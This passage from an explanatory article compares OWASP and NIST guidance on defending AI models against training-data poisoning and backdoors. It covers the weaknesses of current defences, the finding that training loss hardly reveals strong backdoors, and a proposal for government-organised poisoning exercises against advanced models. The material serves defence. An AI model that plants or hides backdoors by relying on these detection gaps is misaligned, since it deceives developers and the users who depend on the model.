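OWASP covers much of the same material in ten short measures, including tracking data's origins, keeping versions of datasets and vetting vendors. It also recommends storing information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it, so that a company can correct it without retraining. OWASP advises monitoring the training loss and setting thresholds for suspicious outputs, but doesn't suggest values. The loss hardly differed between Pallakonda and colleagues' strongest and weakest backdoors.

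NIST is more open about the weaknesses of defences. It notes in its taxonomy that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. One method needs thousands of extra models just to train its detector. Another, differential privacy, limits each example's influence but can make the whole model less accurate.

None of the three specifies what share of poisoned examples a filter should catch, how many false alarms are acceptable or how many poisoned examples a model can tolerate, and none estimates what a small company would spend. A company could follow all the advice and still not know whether 50 poisoned examples would get through.

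Banerjee and Aarne think data checks and model checks are both significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that the market will pay for the research. They propose that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison the most advanced models. If the attackers kept a list of what they planted, the exercises could measure how much of it the developer's usual checks catch.
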